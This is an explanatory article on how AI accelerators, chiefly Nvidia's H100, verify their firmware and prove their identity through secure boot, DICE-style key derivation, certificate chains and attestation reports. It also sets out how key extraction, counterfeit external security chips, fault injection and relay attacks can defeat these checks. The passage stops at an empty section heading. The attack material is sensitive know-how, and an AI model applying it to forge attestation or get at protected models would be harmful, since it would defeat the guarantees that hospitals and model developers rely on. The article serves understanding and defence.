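# How AI accelerators prove their firmware and identity, and how key extraction and counterfeit security chips defeat the proof

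## What a root of trust does and how it can be defeated

AI accelerators, of which Nvidia's H100 is probably the best known, are processors that specialise in the arithmetic behind AI models. People often depend on an accelerator that someone else houses. A hospital may rent one from a cloud provider and load patient records onto it. A developer may install a valuable model on a customer's machines and want to keep the model's contents from that customer. Both need to check remotely that the hardware is genuine and that it runs unaltered firmware, the low-level software on the device's own processors.

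Manufacturers build a small security processor into the device. It checks the firmware at startup and signs statements about what the device is and what it runs. Cloud providers rely on these statements when they sell confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide data and code from the machine's operator.

A root of trust is the component whose correct behaviour everyone assumes, and on which trust in everything else on the device depends. It may be part of the accelerator's own silicon (an on-die root of trust) or a separate chip on the same circuit board (an external security chip). The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes the definition "a starting point that is implicitly trusted" in its entry *roots of trust*. The entry *root of trust* in the Estonian glossary AKIT gives a definition from an international standard, in which the component must always behave as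 expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". If an attacker defeats the root of trust, nothing else on the device will reveal it.

### Hashes, signatures and certificate chains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 512 bits for the common function SHA-512. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so the hash works as a fingerprint of the file. Engineers call the hash of firmware, or of its configuration, a measurement.

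A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. The holder uses the private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches that message and that key. The check doesn't show who used the private key, so if two people have copies of it, no one can tell their signatures apart.

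A public key doesn't show whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder, such as an Nvidia chip. Manufacturers arrange certificates in a chain, in which the manufacturer's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, perhaps one for a product line, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for an individual chip's key. Whoever checks the chain needs only the root public key in advance. The manufacturer can later revoke a key, certificate or firmware version, which means declaring that people should no longer trust it.

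*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a general model from the Internet Engineering Task Force, gives the typical case of a manufacturer's certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the device's hardware. The certificate covers only conditions on the day the factory issued it, so if someone later extracts the private key, the certificate still passes every mathematical test.

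### Secure boot and attestation

Secure boot is a startup sequence in which each stage checks the signature of the next and runs it only if the signature is valid. Microchip's *Secure Boot*, a guide from a maker of external security chips, describes a root of trust that authenticates the first piece of changeable code, after which each layer authenticates the next. The very first code usually sits in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can alter after manufacture. A mistake in that code can last as long as the chip because, as NIST notes in its guidance on server hardware, even the manufacturer may not be able to patch it.

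Attestation is a signed report of a device's identity and measurements, which a remote party checks. It needs a different startup routine, called measured boot. *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* explains that each stage of a measured boot records the hash of the next stage in a protected place and continues without verifying it. Bad firmware still runs, but its hash is recorded, so another party can read the record later and decide how to respond.

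Many devices use both secure boot and attestation, because secure boot alone gives a remote customer nothing to inspect. The device accepts or rejects firmware on its own, and it may accept an old version with a known security hole because that version's signature is still valid. An attestation report shows the customer which version is on the device.

A measurement describes the firmware when it was measured, normally at startup. Birkholz and colleagues note that the values in a report may be much older than the signature on it. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (2022) describes an attack that exploits this gap (TOCTOU stands for "time of check to time of use"). An intruder who takes over running firmware through a software bug does not change the startup measurement.

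### Device secrets, fuses and DICE

To sign reports, a device needs a private key that nobody else has. Chip makers commonly store this key, or a secret from which the chip can compute it, in fuses. Fuses are one-time-programmable memory. The factory sets each bit once, and the bit keeps its value without power.

The device key, which establishes a chip's identity, usually does not sign the reports. A separate attestation key signs them, and the device key is used to authenticate that key. *Peacock* (2026) describes this arrangement in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip in most personal computers. The TPM cannot sign reports with its permanent identity key, so it generates an attestation key, and the remote party has to confirm that this key belongs to the same chip.

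A scheme called DICE, short for Device Identifier Composition Engine, ties the attestation key to the firmware as well as to the chip. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, publishes the standard, and *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) lists Microchip and NXP among the chip makers that have adopted it. Android's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* gives a plain account of the start of the process. The ROM reads a random secret, typically from fuses, and then closes a hardware latch so that no later code can read it. The latch opens again only at the next startup. Before handing over control, the ROM measures the first piece of firmware and mixes that measurement with the secret. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives the calculation as:

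CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

UDS is the unique device secret, FMC is the "first measured code" (the first firmware to run), and H is a hash function. HMAC is a keyed hash. Its key here is the UDS, and nobody can compute the result without it. The result is the CDI, or "compound device identifier", which is also secret. The ROM passes the CDI to the firmware it has just measured. The standard also permits a plain hash of the two values joined, H(UDS || H(FMC)), but says that HMAC protects the device secret better.

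The calculation is one-way, so firmware that receives the CDI cannot compute the UDS from it. If an attacker replaces the firmware, H(FMC) and therefore the CDI change, and the new firmware never receives the old value. A legitimate security patch also changes the CDI, so the patched device needs a new certificate for its new key.

Later stages repeat the step. In Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, each stage uses its own CDI in place of the device secret and combines it with a hash of the next stage's code and settings:

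CDI(n+1) = KDF(CDI(n), H(inputs of stage n+1))

KDF stands for key derivation function, which turns one secret into another. Each stage also computes a signing key pair from its CDI, and the previous stage signs the certificate for that pair. The key pair at the top of the chain comes directly from the device secret. The manufacturer certifies its public half, and the chip destroys its working copy of the private half before any changeable firmware runs.

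AI hardware uses the scheme too. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes an accelerator whose attestation key depends on the individual device, its bootloader and the software that manages its protected mode. The device generates its own secret with a hardware random number generator when it first starts up. Google's profile also allows the manufacturer to generate the secret elsewhere and load it in the factory, which then has to keep it safe as well.

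The formulas imply that a leaked UDS is much more damaging than a leaked CDI. Someone who learns a single CDI can impersonate that device only with that firmware, because a firmware update produces a new CDI that the thief does not have. Someone who learns the UDS can compute the device's keys for every firmware version, including future ones, because the other inputs are mostly hashes of firmware that the manufacturer distributes. The only obstacle would be an additional secret input, which Google's profile offers as an option.

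### A worked example

Suppose a developer has put an encrypted model on a rented accelerator and wants to release the decryption key only to a genuine device with approved firmware. The developer's server acts as the verifier. The manufacturer has published 91C4 as the measurement of the approved firmware (real measurements are much longer).

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, say 5582, and sends it to the device. Engineers call this number a nonce.
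2. The device puts 5582 and its own measurement, 91C4, into a report. It signs the report with its attestation key and returns it with its certificates.
3. The verifier checks that the signature fits the report and that the report contains 5582.
4. The verifier follows the certificates from the attestation key up to the manufacturer's root key.
5. The verifier checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any of the certificates or the firmware version.
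6. The verifier compares 91C4 with the published value. If they agree, it releases the decryption key.

Nvidia runs online services that support attestation. One supplies expected measurements, another provides revocation status, and a remote attestation service checks reports for customers.

These steps block simple frauds. A recording of last week's report fails because it contains last week's number, and a home-made key fails because it has no certificate from the manufacturer. Altered firmware has a different measurement, perhaps E20B. The firmware could still write 91C4 into the report, but on a DICE device the certificate for its signing key would contain E20B.

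### Four ways to cheat

An attacker with the hardware on a workbench has better options. They can copy the key, replace the chip that does the checking, cause an error in the check, or relay a genuine device's response.

Once an attacker has copied the private key out of a genuine chip, a program on an ordinary computer can sign 5582 and 91C4, attach the genuine certificates, and produce a report that passes without an accelerator. Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* describes this attack for TPMs. Malware that has the extracted key, the chip's certificate and a list of good measurements can imitate the chip perfectly, even without a network connection. Only revocation can stop this, and the manufacturer must first find out about the theft.

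The damage from a stolen key depends on how many devices share it. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, a textbook chapter on attacks against security chips, compares two kinds of smartcard. Pay-television cards often held one universal key, so a single break let pirates make any number of counterfeits, while breaking a bank card exposes only one account. Accelerators are more like bank cards, because each device key is unique to its chip. Even so, a thief can use one stolen key to sign for any number of accelerators that don't exist, until somebody notices the same identity in two places.

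On boards where an external security chip checks the firmware, the owner can replace that chip with one that approves any firmware. The counterfeit needs no secret key if the rest of the board never authenticates the chip. *SoK*, a review by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, recommends that chips authenticate each other cryptographically, so that nobody can substitute one without learning the original's keys. A counterfeit can let bad firmware start, but a remote verifier is harder to fool than the board because the counterfeit has no certified key of its own to sign a report with.

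A genuine chip whose keys are still secret can also perform a check incorrectly. Harrison and colleagues recount that Microsoft's first Xbox used a poor choice of hash function to check its startup code, and that hackers found ways to change the code without changing the hash. On the later Xbox 360, hackers disturbed the processor's reset signal for an instant, so that a comparison of two different hashes found no difference and the console ran their code. This technique, called fault injection, disturbs a chip's power, clock or circuitry so briefly that the chip keeps running but skips or miscomputes a check. Microsoft eventually stopped the attack with random delays, repeated checks and better filtering inside the processor.

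If an error makes the chip accept bad firmware but the chip still measures it correctly, the attestation report reveals the bad firmware. If the error affects the measurement itself, bad firmware can receive the secrets meant for good firmware, and the report shows nothing wrong.

In a relay attack, the attacker doesn't need to tamper with a chip or extract a key. The machine that should answer passes the nonce, 5582, to a genuine accelerator somewhere else and sends back that accelerator's report. Parno named this the cuckoo attack. It works because the certificate guarantees only that the key belongs to some genuine chip, and the verifier can't tell which chip is in the machine it is dealing with. *PRA-TLS* (2026) distinguishes relay, in which another legitimate machine answers the current request, from replay, in which an attacker reuses old evidence. A nonce prevents replay but not relay.

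Parno rejected timing the reply as a way to detect a distant device. Such a device should take longer to answer, but the TPMs of the day took half a second or more to sign, with a good deal of variation, and a signal at the speed of light can circle the earth about four times while one of them computes a signature. Plugging a cable into the machine is not enough either. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) shows that malware on the machine can forward the messages to an accomplice device.

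In the worked example, the developer could encrypt the decryption key so that only the device that signed the report can read it. This would keep the key from the machine in the middle as long as the genuine device can protect its contents from whoever possesses it. In Parno's version of the attack, the adversary possesses the genuine device.

### The owner as adversary

An AI accelerator's root of trust may have to guard against the device's owner or the data centre's operator, who has unlimited physical access. Computer security usually assumes instead that the owner wants the device protected and that the intruder comes in over the network. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases a device's user or owner must not be able to extract its keys, because they could then forge evidence. They add that a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises but distrust the same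 model in someone else's hands.

The two adversaries have very different access. In *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024), a remote attacker can exploit software bugs and read or change unprotected memory. The paper's "physical intrusive" adversary can take the device offline for a while and read or change any memory, including the part meant to hold secrets. An owner also has time, and can buy several identical devices and ruin some of them for practice. A remote intruder typically works on someone else's live system and risks discovery with each attempt.

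Designers have not always tried to protect security chips from physical attacks by their owners. According to Parno, TPMs were cheap partly because their designers chose to protect them only against software attacks. A verifier who relies on such a chip while an adversary possesses it is relying on physical protection that the specification does not include.

### Board-level and chip-level attacks

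Physical attacks are either board-level, targeting the circuit board's parts, wires and signals, or chip-level, opening a chip to read or alter its silicon or metal layers. Harrison and colleagues count fault injection as board-level when the attacker manipulates an intact chip through its power supply or reset line. Fault injection with a laser on exposed silicon would be chip-level. Replacing an external security chip is a board-level attack. A relay attack may need no physical work on the target.

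Attacking a circuit board is much cheaper than attacking a chip. By the same review's estimate, features on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip, and a soldering iron and a microscope are enough for much of the work. Many designers therefore treat the edge of the chip as the boundary of trust. They keep secrets inside the chip and encrypt or authenticate whatever crosses the board, so that an attacker has to open the chip to get any further.

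Whether the cost of opening a chip deters attackers depends on the value of what the chip protects. Harrison and colleagues report that Microsoft did not worry about chip-level attacks on the Xbox One because opening a chip costs more than several video games. An accelerator that guards a valuable AI model offers a much bigger reward, and the review accepts that chip-level attacks become a realistic threat when the system is critical and the adversary is a state.

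The tools have also become easier to get. Chip-level work often requires a focused ion beam workstation, which can cut and deposit material at a scale of tens of nanometres. Anderson says that one rents for about a hundred dollars an hour and that skilled reverse engineers are now the scarce resource. Such attackers can tamper with fuses. For example, some chips have a factory test mode that reads out all their memory. The maker blows a fuse to disable this mode, but attackers have found the fuse and bridged it.

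Strong physical protection exists. IBM's 4758, a security module for banks, had a sensing membrane around its electronics so that it could erase its keys if anyone cut in. Anderson and a group of students attacked it for about five years and never found a way through the hardware, though they did find flaws in the banking software that ran on it. But tamper sensors can also erase keys when there is no attack. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, and a module that erases its keys when frozen may not survive delivery. Anderson's group bought some modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived.

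## How an Nvidia H100 checks its firmware and proves its identity

The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU) that data centres use mainly for AI. It belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation and was the first GPU on the market to offer confidential computing. Nvidia has published overviews of how the H100 starts up and proves its identity, but no full specification, and most of the firmware is closed source.

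Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper for the 2026 MLSys conference. They studied a server with eight H100s and AMD processors. They assigned one GPU to a confidential virtual machine, a virtual computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the server's operator cannot read it.

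The researchers could not look inside the GPU, so they recorded what passed between it and the software on the server. They added logging code to Nvidia's open-source kernel drivers, which let the operating system control the GPU. For the closed-source software, they loaded modified libraries that recorded each call. They also intercepted the functions that fetch attestation reports and certificates, and compared all their observations with Nvidia's white paper, talks and patents.

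This method gives good evidence about the messages that enter and leave the GPU, but weaker evidence about what happens inside it. For the internals, the researchers relied partly on patents, which companies word broadly to cover many possible designs.

### The three security processors

Three microcontrollers on the H100's own silicon do most of the security work:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware that follows. It is the H100's on-die root of trust.
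- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU. It sets up the hardware, allocates resources and exchanges encrypted messages with the driver.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) decrypts incoming data, checks signed commands and wipes memory that a customer has finished with. It can decrypt but not encrypt.

The startup order is the external security chip (if present), FSP, GSP, then SEC2, according to a thread on Nvidia's developer forum about how SEC2 relates to the on-die root of trust. Gu and colleagues attribute the thread's answers to an Nvidia engineer.

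### From power-on to running firmware

On boards with an external security chip, that chip starts first and checks the FSP's firmware, which the FSP's own boot ROM then checks again. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power and does not depend on the server's main processor. It has finished its own secure boot and is waiting for instructions by the time the server loads nova-core, a new open-source driver for Nvidia GPUs.

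The next two pieces of firmware are the GSP's first mutable code (FMC) and its resource manager. "Mutable" here means that Nvidia can change the code after manufacture. Both normally come with the driver, which makes them easy to update. But it also means that the GPU receives them from a computer that it has no reason to trust. Gu and colleagues describe the process in five steps:

1. The driver extracts the two firmware images from its files and places them in ordinary, unprotected system memory. It also works out how much GPU memory the firmware will need.
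2. The driver sends the FSP a message that gives the location of the FMC and the data for checking it.
3. The FSP copies the FMC and checks its signature. If the signature is valid, the FMC starts.
4. The FMC copies the resource manager into GPU memory and checks it too.
5. The FMC directs the GSP to the first instruction of the resource manager, and the GSP begins normal operation.

In step 3, the FSP copies the image before checking it. If it checked the image in system memory and copied it afterwards, a hostile operator could swap the image between the check and the copy.

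According to the forum thread, the GSP then starts SEC2. Gu and colleagues could not observe this handover, which happens entirely inside the GPU.

### The driver's message to the FSP

The message in step 2 contains:

- the address of the FMC image in system memory
- a SHA-384 hash of the image, which is 48 bytes long
- an RSA-3K public key and a signature, each 384 bytes long on the H100 (RSA is a widely used signature scheme, and 3K refers to its 3,072-bit keys)
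- the position and size of an area of GPU memory for firmware services
- the address of the GSP's startup settings.

The FSP replies with a success or error code. If it rejects the FMC, the GSP's resource manager never starts.

The kernel documentation expands FMC as "Falcon Microcontroller", after an older Nvidia processor design, while Gu and colleagues expand it as "First Mutable Code". Both names refer to the same firmware.

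### Why the hardware needs its own copy of something

The public key in this message comes in the same file as the firmware it is supposed to authenticate. In the Linux kernel source code (2026), the driver reads the hash, the public key and the signature from three sections of the firmware file and passes them to the FSP. Anyone who can write a firmware file can fill in those sections.

An attacker could write a malicious firmware image, hash it, sign the hash with the private key from a new RSA key pair, and put the public key in the file. The hash would match the image and the signature would match the key, even though Nvidia never signed the image.

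A safe design therefore needs three checks. If F is the firmware image, h the supplied hash, pk the supplied public key and s the signature, the checks are:

- Hash check: H(F) = h
- Signature check: Verify(pk, h, s) = true
- Key check: H(pk) = a value fixed in the hardware

The attacker can pass the hash and signature checks using a laptop. To pass the key check, they would have to steal Nvidia's private key or find a different public key with the same hash, and a good hash function makes finding one impractical. The hardware could store the whole public key, but for an H100 key that would take 384 bytes, while the hash would take 48.

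The documentation for other designs describes the key check. One example is Caliptra, an open root of trust published by the CHIPS Alliance, an industry group. Its ROM hashes the public keys that come with the firmware and compares the result with a value stored in fuses. If the two differ, the chip does not start.

Nvidia documents a similar arrangement for Jetson, its family of small computers for robots and other devices. According to Nvidia's *Secure Boot* guide, the Jetson Thor series has a fuse value that covers sixteen public keys, any of which can authenticate a startup image. Fifteen of the keys are revocable, so the loss of one signing key need not compromise every chip permanently.

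The public documents on the H100 describe only the hash check and the signature check. According to the kernel documentation, the FSP verifies the signature "against the provided public key and hash". The documentation does not mention the FSP comparing the key with any value inside the chip.

The H100 almost certainly performs a key check all the same. Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) states that Nvidia signs all firmware on the GPU and that the GPU verifies the signature before running the firmware. Without a key check, that statement would be false, and loading hostile firmware would be trivial.

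But outsiders do not know whether the comparison value is in fuses or in ROM, or whether the H100 accepts more than one signing key. They also do not know whether Nvidia could revoke a key on GPUs it has already sold, which customers would need to know if one of its signing keys leaked.

### The older Ampere sequence

Ampere, the data-centre generation before Hopper, has no FSP. Its chain of trust begins in SEC2's boot ROM, which checks a program called the Booter. The Booter runs on SEC2 and loads the GSP's resource manager.

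The driver must do much more on Ampere. It must extract code from the VBIOS (the startup firmware stored on the card), operate both SEC2 and the GSP, and run several programs in the right order. One of these programs is FWSEC, which verifies firmware after a reset and loads it onto the GPU's other microcontrollers, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*.

FWSEC runs in "heavy secure" mode. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, code in this mode can access almost everything on the chip, and the hardware checks the code's signature before running it. Heavy-secure code can then check and start less privileged programs on other microcontrollers.

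On Hopper and later data-centre GPUs, one message and one reply replace most of this work. Hubbard (2026) patched the Linux driver to add the new route alongside the old one, and the driver now selects between them by GPU generation. The kernel code lists Turing, Ampere and Ada as generations without an FSP.

In both sequences, trust starts from ROM inside the chip. The newer sequence mainly reduces the number of programs and the driver's work.

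Public documentation covers old firmware versions in more detail for Ampere than for Hopper. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *TLV Tags in Nova Firmware Images*, the Booter's file contains several signatures and a version number. The driver picks the right signature using this number and a register that reflects the chip's fuses. The document lists no such number for the FMC. Nvidia's threat model includes attacks that load old software, so the FMC image may contain some protection that the driver does not need to read.

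### Blackwell and Rubin

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, also boots through the FSP. Hubbard notes that Hopper uses version 1 of the message exchange and Blackwell uses version 2.

The signature scheme has changed too, which came out almost by accident in June 2026, when developers of the Linux driver were discussing how much space to reserve for keys. Courbot (2026) took them all to be RSA keys of 384 bytes and was surprised by a comment in the code that allowed shorter ones. The next day Tabi (2026) posted the actual lengths:

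| Chip | Generation | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH100 | Hopper | 384 bytes | 384 bytes |
| GB100 | Blackwell | 97 bytes | 96 bytes |
| GB202 | Blackwell | 97 bytes | 96 bytes |
| GB10B | Blackwell | 384 bytes | 384 bytes |
| GR100 | Rubin | 97 bytes | 96 bytes |

Tabi questioned the figure of 97 and offered to ask colleagues about it. It is probably the length in bytes of a public key on the elliptic curve P-384. According to *154 p384*, the documentation of a programming library, such a key takes 97 bytes uncompressed, with one byte for the format and 48 for each of two coordinates. The library takes a P-384 signature as two numbers of 48 bytes each. Nvidia has therefore probably moved most of these chips from RSA to elliptic-curve signatures, although the lengths are the only evidence. The description of the key as "RSA-3K" fits the H100 but not most of its successors.

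Sources differ on what SEC2 does when a Blackwell GPU starts. The kernel documentation describes no role for it in starting either Hopper or Blackwell GPUs. Gu and colleagues read Nvidia's other open-source driver and found signs that, from Blackwell onwards, SEC2 can also start the GSP. In the forum post *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, an error log from a small desktop computer with a Blackwell chip includes "SEC2 secure boot timeout". Perhaps some Blackwell chips start through the FSP and others through SEC2.

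Even less is public about Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises confidential computing on Rubin GPUs and across a whole rack, but does not explain how the GPUs start. The key and signature lengths in Tabi's message are among the few technical details available.

### The device key and the attestation key

For attestation, each H100 has its own device key, which Nvidia calls the device identity key. It is a 384-bit elliptic-curve key.

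According to Nertney, the factory burns each chip's private key into its fuses, keeps the public key, and destroys every other copy of the private key. Customers have to trust Nvidia that the factory does this properly. If it does, a thief cannot get the private keys from Nvidia's records and has to extract each one from its chip.

The GPU recomputes its attestation key at each full reset. Gu and colleagues describe a calculation much like DICE, in which the GPU combines a secret stored in its fuses with measurements of its firmware, so the key changes only when the firmware does. The device key then signs a certificate for the attestation key.

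Gu and colleagues do not specify whether the fused secret in this calculation is the device key itself or a separate value. The difference may matter little to a thief, because someone with a copy of the device key could generate an attestation key, sign a certificate for it, and put any firmware measurements they liked into both the certificate and the report.

### The five certificates

A customer's verifier collects a chain of five certificates:

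| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | Contains the public key for checking reports |
| Device Identity | GPU | Identifies this chip as a genuine Nvidia GPU |
| Provisioner | Driver | Belongs to the Nvidia authority that certifies device keys |
| Model | Driver | Links the Provisioner certificate to the root |
| Root | Driver | Anchors the whole chain |

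The verifier discards the root certificate that comes from the driver and uses its own stored copy. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the driver could supply a false root and a complete chain of false certificates. A firmware file that includes its own public key poses the same problem, and in both cases the checker has to hold something that the attacker did not supply.

The verifier then asks Nvidia's online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists three possible answers: "good", "revoked" and "unknown". Each request contains a nonce, so an attacker cannot replay an old "good" answer after a revocation. If Nvidia has put a certificate on hold, the results include a warning.

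Customers can run the checks locally on machines with no internet connection, but Nertney warns that the revocation information may then be out of date. An offline verifier could keep accepting a stolen key long after Nvidia revoked it.

### The report and its 64 measurements

Once the certificates pass, the verifier sends the GPU a nonce of at least 128 bits and asks for an attestation report.

The report has room for 64 measurement records. Each contains a hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings, together with its format and size. A separate block identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. Nvidia selected the settings that matter most for security, because measuring every register and all of the GPU's memory would be impractical.

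According to the forum thread, these measurements are stored in registers that firmware can "extend". In this technique, common in security chips, the hardware combines each new hash with the value already there, so firmware that starts later can add to the record but cannot replace it with a clean one.

The verifier reads the two version numbers from the report and downloads Nvidia's file of reference values for each version. Nvidia signs these files, and the verifier checks their signatures and certificates before it compares the measurements with the reference values.

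Nvidia's list of results includes several further checks:

- whether the firmware identity in the attestation certificate matches the one in the report
- whether secure boot is on
- whether the GPU's debugging facilities are on.

The firmware identity check catches the false measurement in the earlier worked example, unless the altered firmware can also use the device key to sign a new certificate for itself.

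If everything passes, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state. Programs cannot run on it in confidential mode until then.

### Who does the checking

Customers can run Nvidia's verifier inside their own confidential virtual machine or send the evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which checks it and returns a signed result. To stop replays, the service stores each nonce for 24 hours. Nertney adds that the record is in one server's memory, so only that server would reject a repeat.

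Whether a GPU passes can depend on the customer's own policy, which the service applies to the results. An owner who knows why some measurements differ from the reference values can choose to accept them. Anyone relying on another organisation's pass therefore needs to know which policy it used.

Passing attestation shows the state of the firmware only at the time of the check. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically happening once, at startup, before the customer sends any secrets. This keeps attestation from slowing down the model, but the firmware may then go unchecked during a job that lasts for weeks, unless the customer arranges further checks.

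The driver and the GPU also agree on a shared secret during startup. They derive separate keys from it to protect the traffic between them. Gu and colleagues counted 44 of these keys on the H100. Neither the keys nor the report shows where the GPU is, so an attacker with access to a genuine GPU elsewhere may be able to present that GPU's report instead.

### Which processor holds the key and signs

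The sources disagree about which of the three microcontrollers does the signing:

- In a 2023 talk cited by Gu and colleagues, Nvidia gave the FSP responsibility for attestation.
- Nvidia's patents, in the researchers' reading, give the job to SEC2. Gu and colleagues follow them in one part of their paper, where they write that only SEC2 can access the device key.
- The answers in the forum thread give it to the GSP. Its firmware has one partition that handles the messages and another that signs them.

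The certificates that Gu and colleagues extracted fit the forum's version best. The researchers say that the Device Identity certificate corresponds to the GSP's boot ROM, and that the attestation key depends on the measurement of the GSP's first mutable code. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that only SEC2 can access the device key. SEC2 might hold the device key and certify an attestation key that the GSP then uses, but no public document confirms this.

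Gu and colleagues suspect that Nvidia moved functions between processors as its designs evolved. They argue that it makes no difference to security which processor does what, because all the candidates are inside the part of the GPU that the customer has to trust anyway. This is fair for a customer deciding whether to accept a report. It is less convincing for someone assessing how easily an attacker could get at the attestation key, because the choice of processor affects which firmware bugs could expose the key and which part of the silicon an attacker would have to probe.

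The sources also disagree about where trust begins. Nvidia's white papers and the kernel documentation place the root of trust inside the GPU. The engineer on the forum considers the external security chip more fundamental, because it starts first.

### What else is undocumented

In confidential mode, a firewall blocks the server from most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading every position in a 16-megabyte range, which took a little over four million reads. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 positions, about 0.02%, still returned other values. Some of these registers presumably let operators manage the card. Nvidia has not published what they all do, and the researchers asked it to explain why each must stay accessible.

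They also found that some of the information travelling between the driver and the GPU was not encrypted. The contents of commands to the GSP were protected, but details such as their positions in the queue were not. An operator could observe this activity, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers did not turn this into a complete attack, and they reported their findings to Nvidia. The findings do not provide a way to forge an attestation report, but they show that a GPU with a valid report can still leak information about its work.

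### What Nvidia's threat model excludes

Nvidia's 2023 white paper and a later version both describe the attacks that confidential computing is meant to resist. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists software attacks, attacks on the cryptography, loading old software, replaying old data, and "basic physical attacks". It excludes denial of service and "sophisticated physical attacks".

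An interposer, a device that sits between two components and records or alters the signals, is an example of a basic physical attack. Nvidia aims to stop interposers on PCIe, which connects the GPU to the rest of the server, and on the server's main memory. Gu and colleagues assume a more active operator, who can also unplug the card, install different firmware on it, and move it between virtual machines.

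In the mode that lets eight Hopper GPUs work together for one customer, traffic to the server's processor is encrypted, but traffic between the GPUs is not. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia chose this design for speed. Blackwell GPUs encrypt both kinds of traffic.

Nvidia does not define a sophisticated attack. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip package to probe its internal connections or memory. The memory inside the package is not encrypted, but Nertney explains that Nvidia considers it safe from common tools such as interposers. Fault injection through the power supply can be done with the package closed, and it is unclear from Nvidia's list how Nvidia would classify it.

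Gu and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that modern GPU packages have many dense layers, so anyone who opens one is likely to destroy the chip. This is a good argument about a customer's data, which is lost if the GPU dies during the attack, but a weaker one about the device key, which remains in the fuses when the power is off. An attacker who wants a key can ruin several cards while trying, because one success is enough.

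## The separate security chip on Nvidia boards and what a counterfeit could do

An attacker who wants to avoid opening the GPU can attack a different chip on the same card. Many of Nvidia's data-centre boards have an external security chip, which checks the card's stored firmware before the GPU starts. On Ampere boards this is Microchip's CEC1712, and the H100 probably has the newer CEC1736.

Both models guard flash memory, which is rewritable and keeps its contents without power. A GPU card stores its startup firmware in a flash chip outside the GPU so that Nvidia can update it. Anyone who can write to that flash can plant malware that survives a restart or a new operating system. Microchip's *Protect Against Rootkit and Bootkit Malware* (2020), the launch announcement for the CEC1712, identifies rootkits as the main threat. Rootkits load before the operating system and hide from ordinary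 antivirus software.

A remote intruder might reach the flash through the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets administrators install firmware even when the server is off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and developed nine working exploits. An external security chip can catch bad firmware that arrives this way.

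### What the CEC1712 and CEC1736 do

The CEC1712 is a small microcontroller. In 2020, Microchip sold it from $4.02 each in orders of 10,000. It first runs code stored in ROM, which loads, decrypts and authenticates the chip's own firmware. That firmware then authenticates the firmware of the processor the chip protects. One CEC1712 can protect two processors, each with two flash chips.

Microchip launched the CEC1736 in May 2022. Microchip's *CEC173X-TFLX Real Time Platform Root of Trust Controller* (2024), a data sheet, describes how it starts a system:

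1. At power-on, the CEC1736 holds the protected processor in reset, so that it cannot run anything, and isolates the flash.
2. The CEC1736's ROM checks the chip's own firmware and starts it.
3. That firmware reads a signed table of hashes and checks the images in the flash against it.
4. If the images pass, the CEC1736 releases the processor from reset. If they fail, it enters a recovery mode and waits for good ones.

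After startup, the CEC1736 checks the images again as the processor reads them, and it monitors the connection to the flash. If something sends a forbidden command, such as an instruction to erase the whole flash chip, the CEC1736 can block the command, reset the processor or cut the flash's power.

Like the H100, the chip signs attestation reports with an attestation key that its device key certifies. The device key comes from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output is unique to each chip because it depends on tiny manufacturing differences. An attacker who copied the chip's memory would not get the device key, because the key also depends on the physical circuit.

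The chip can recognise up to 32 keys for the protected processor's firmware, and the board's manufacturer can revoke a key if its private half leaks. A signed table of permissions controls revocation, so an intruder cannot revoke good keys at will. Rollback protection blocks old firmware by applying a similar method to version numbers.

Finally, the chip accepts firmware updates "out of band", meaning over a management connection that bypasses the host computer and its operating system. An administrator can therefore repair a card even if the host is compromised or will not start.

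The data sheet describes a general product that each customer configures. Nvidia has not published its configuration, so its boards may not use every function.

Some evidence suggests that the genuine chip is hard to break. Microchip's *New Real-Time Platform Root of Trust Provides an Entire Chain of Trust* (2022) reports that the security firm Kudelski IoT assessed the hardware in its laboratories. Microchip also advertises an "Enhanced-Basic" rating, the second-lowest of four levels on the JIL scale, which European certification bodies use to rate resistance to attack. But the rating concerns attacks on the chip itself, and someone who removes the chip from the board does not have to defeat its protections.

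### The Ampere boards that Nvidia sold without the chip

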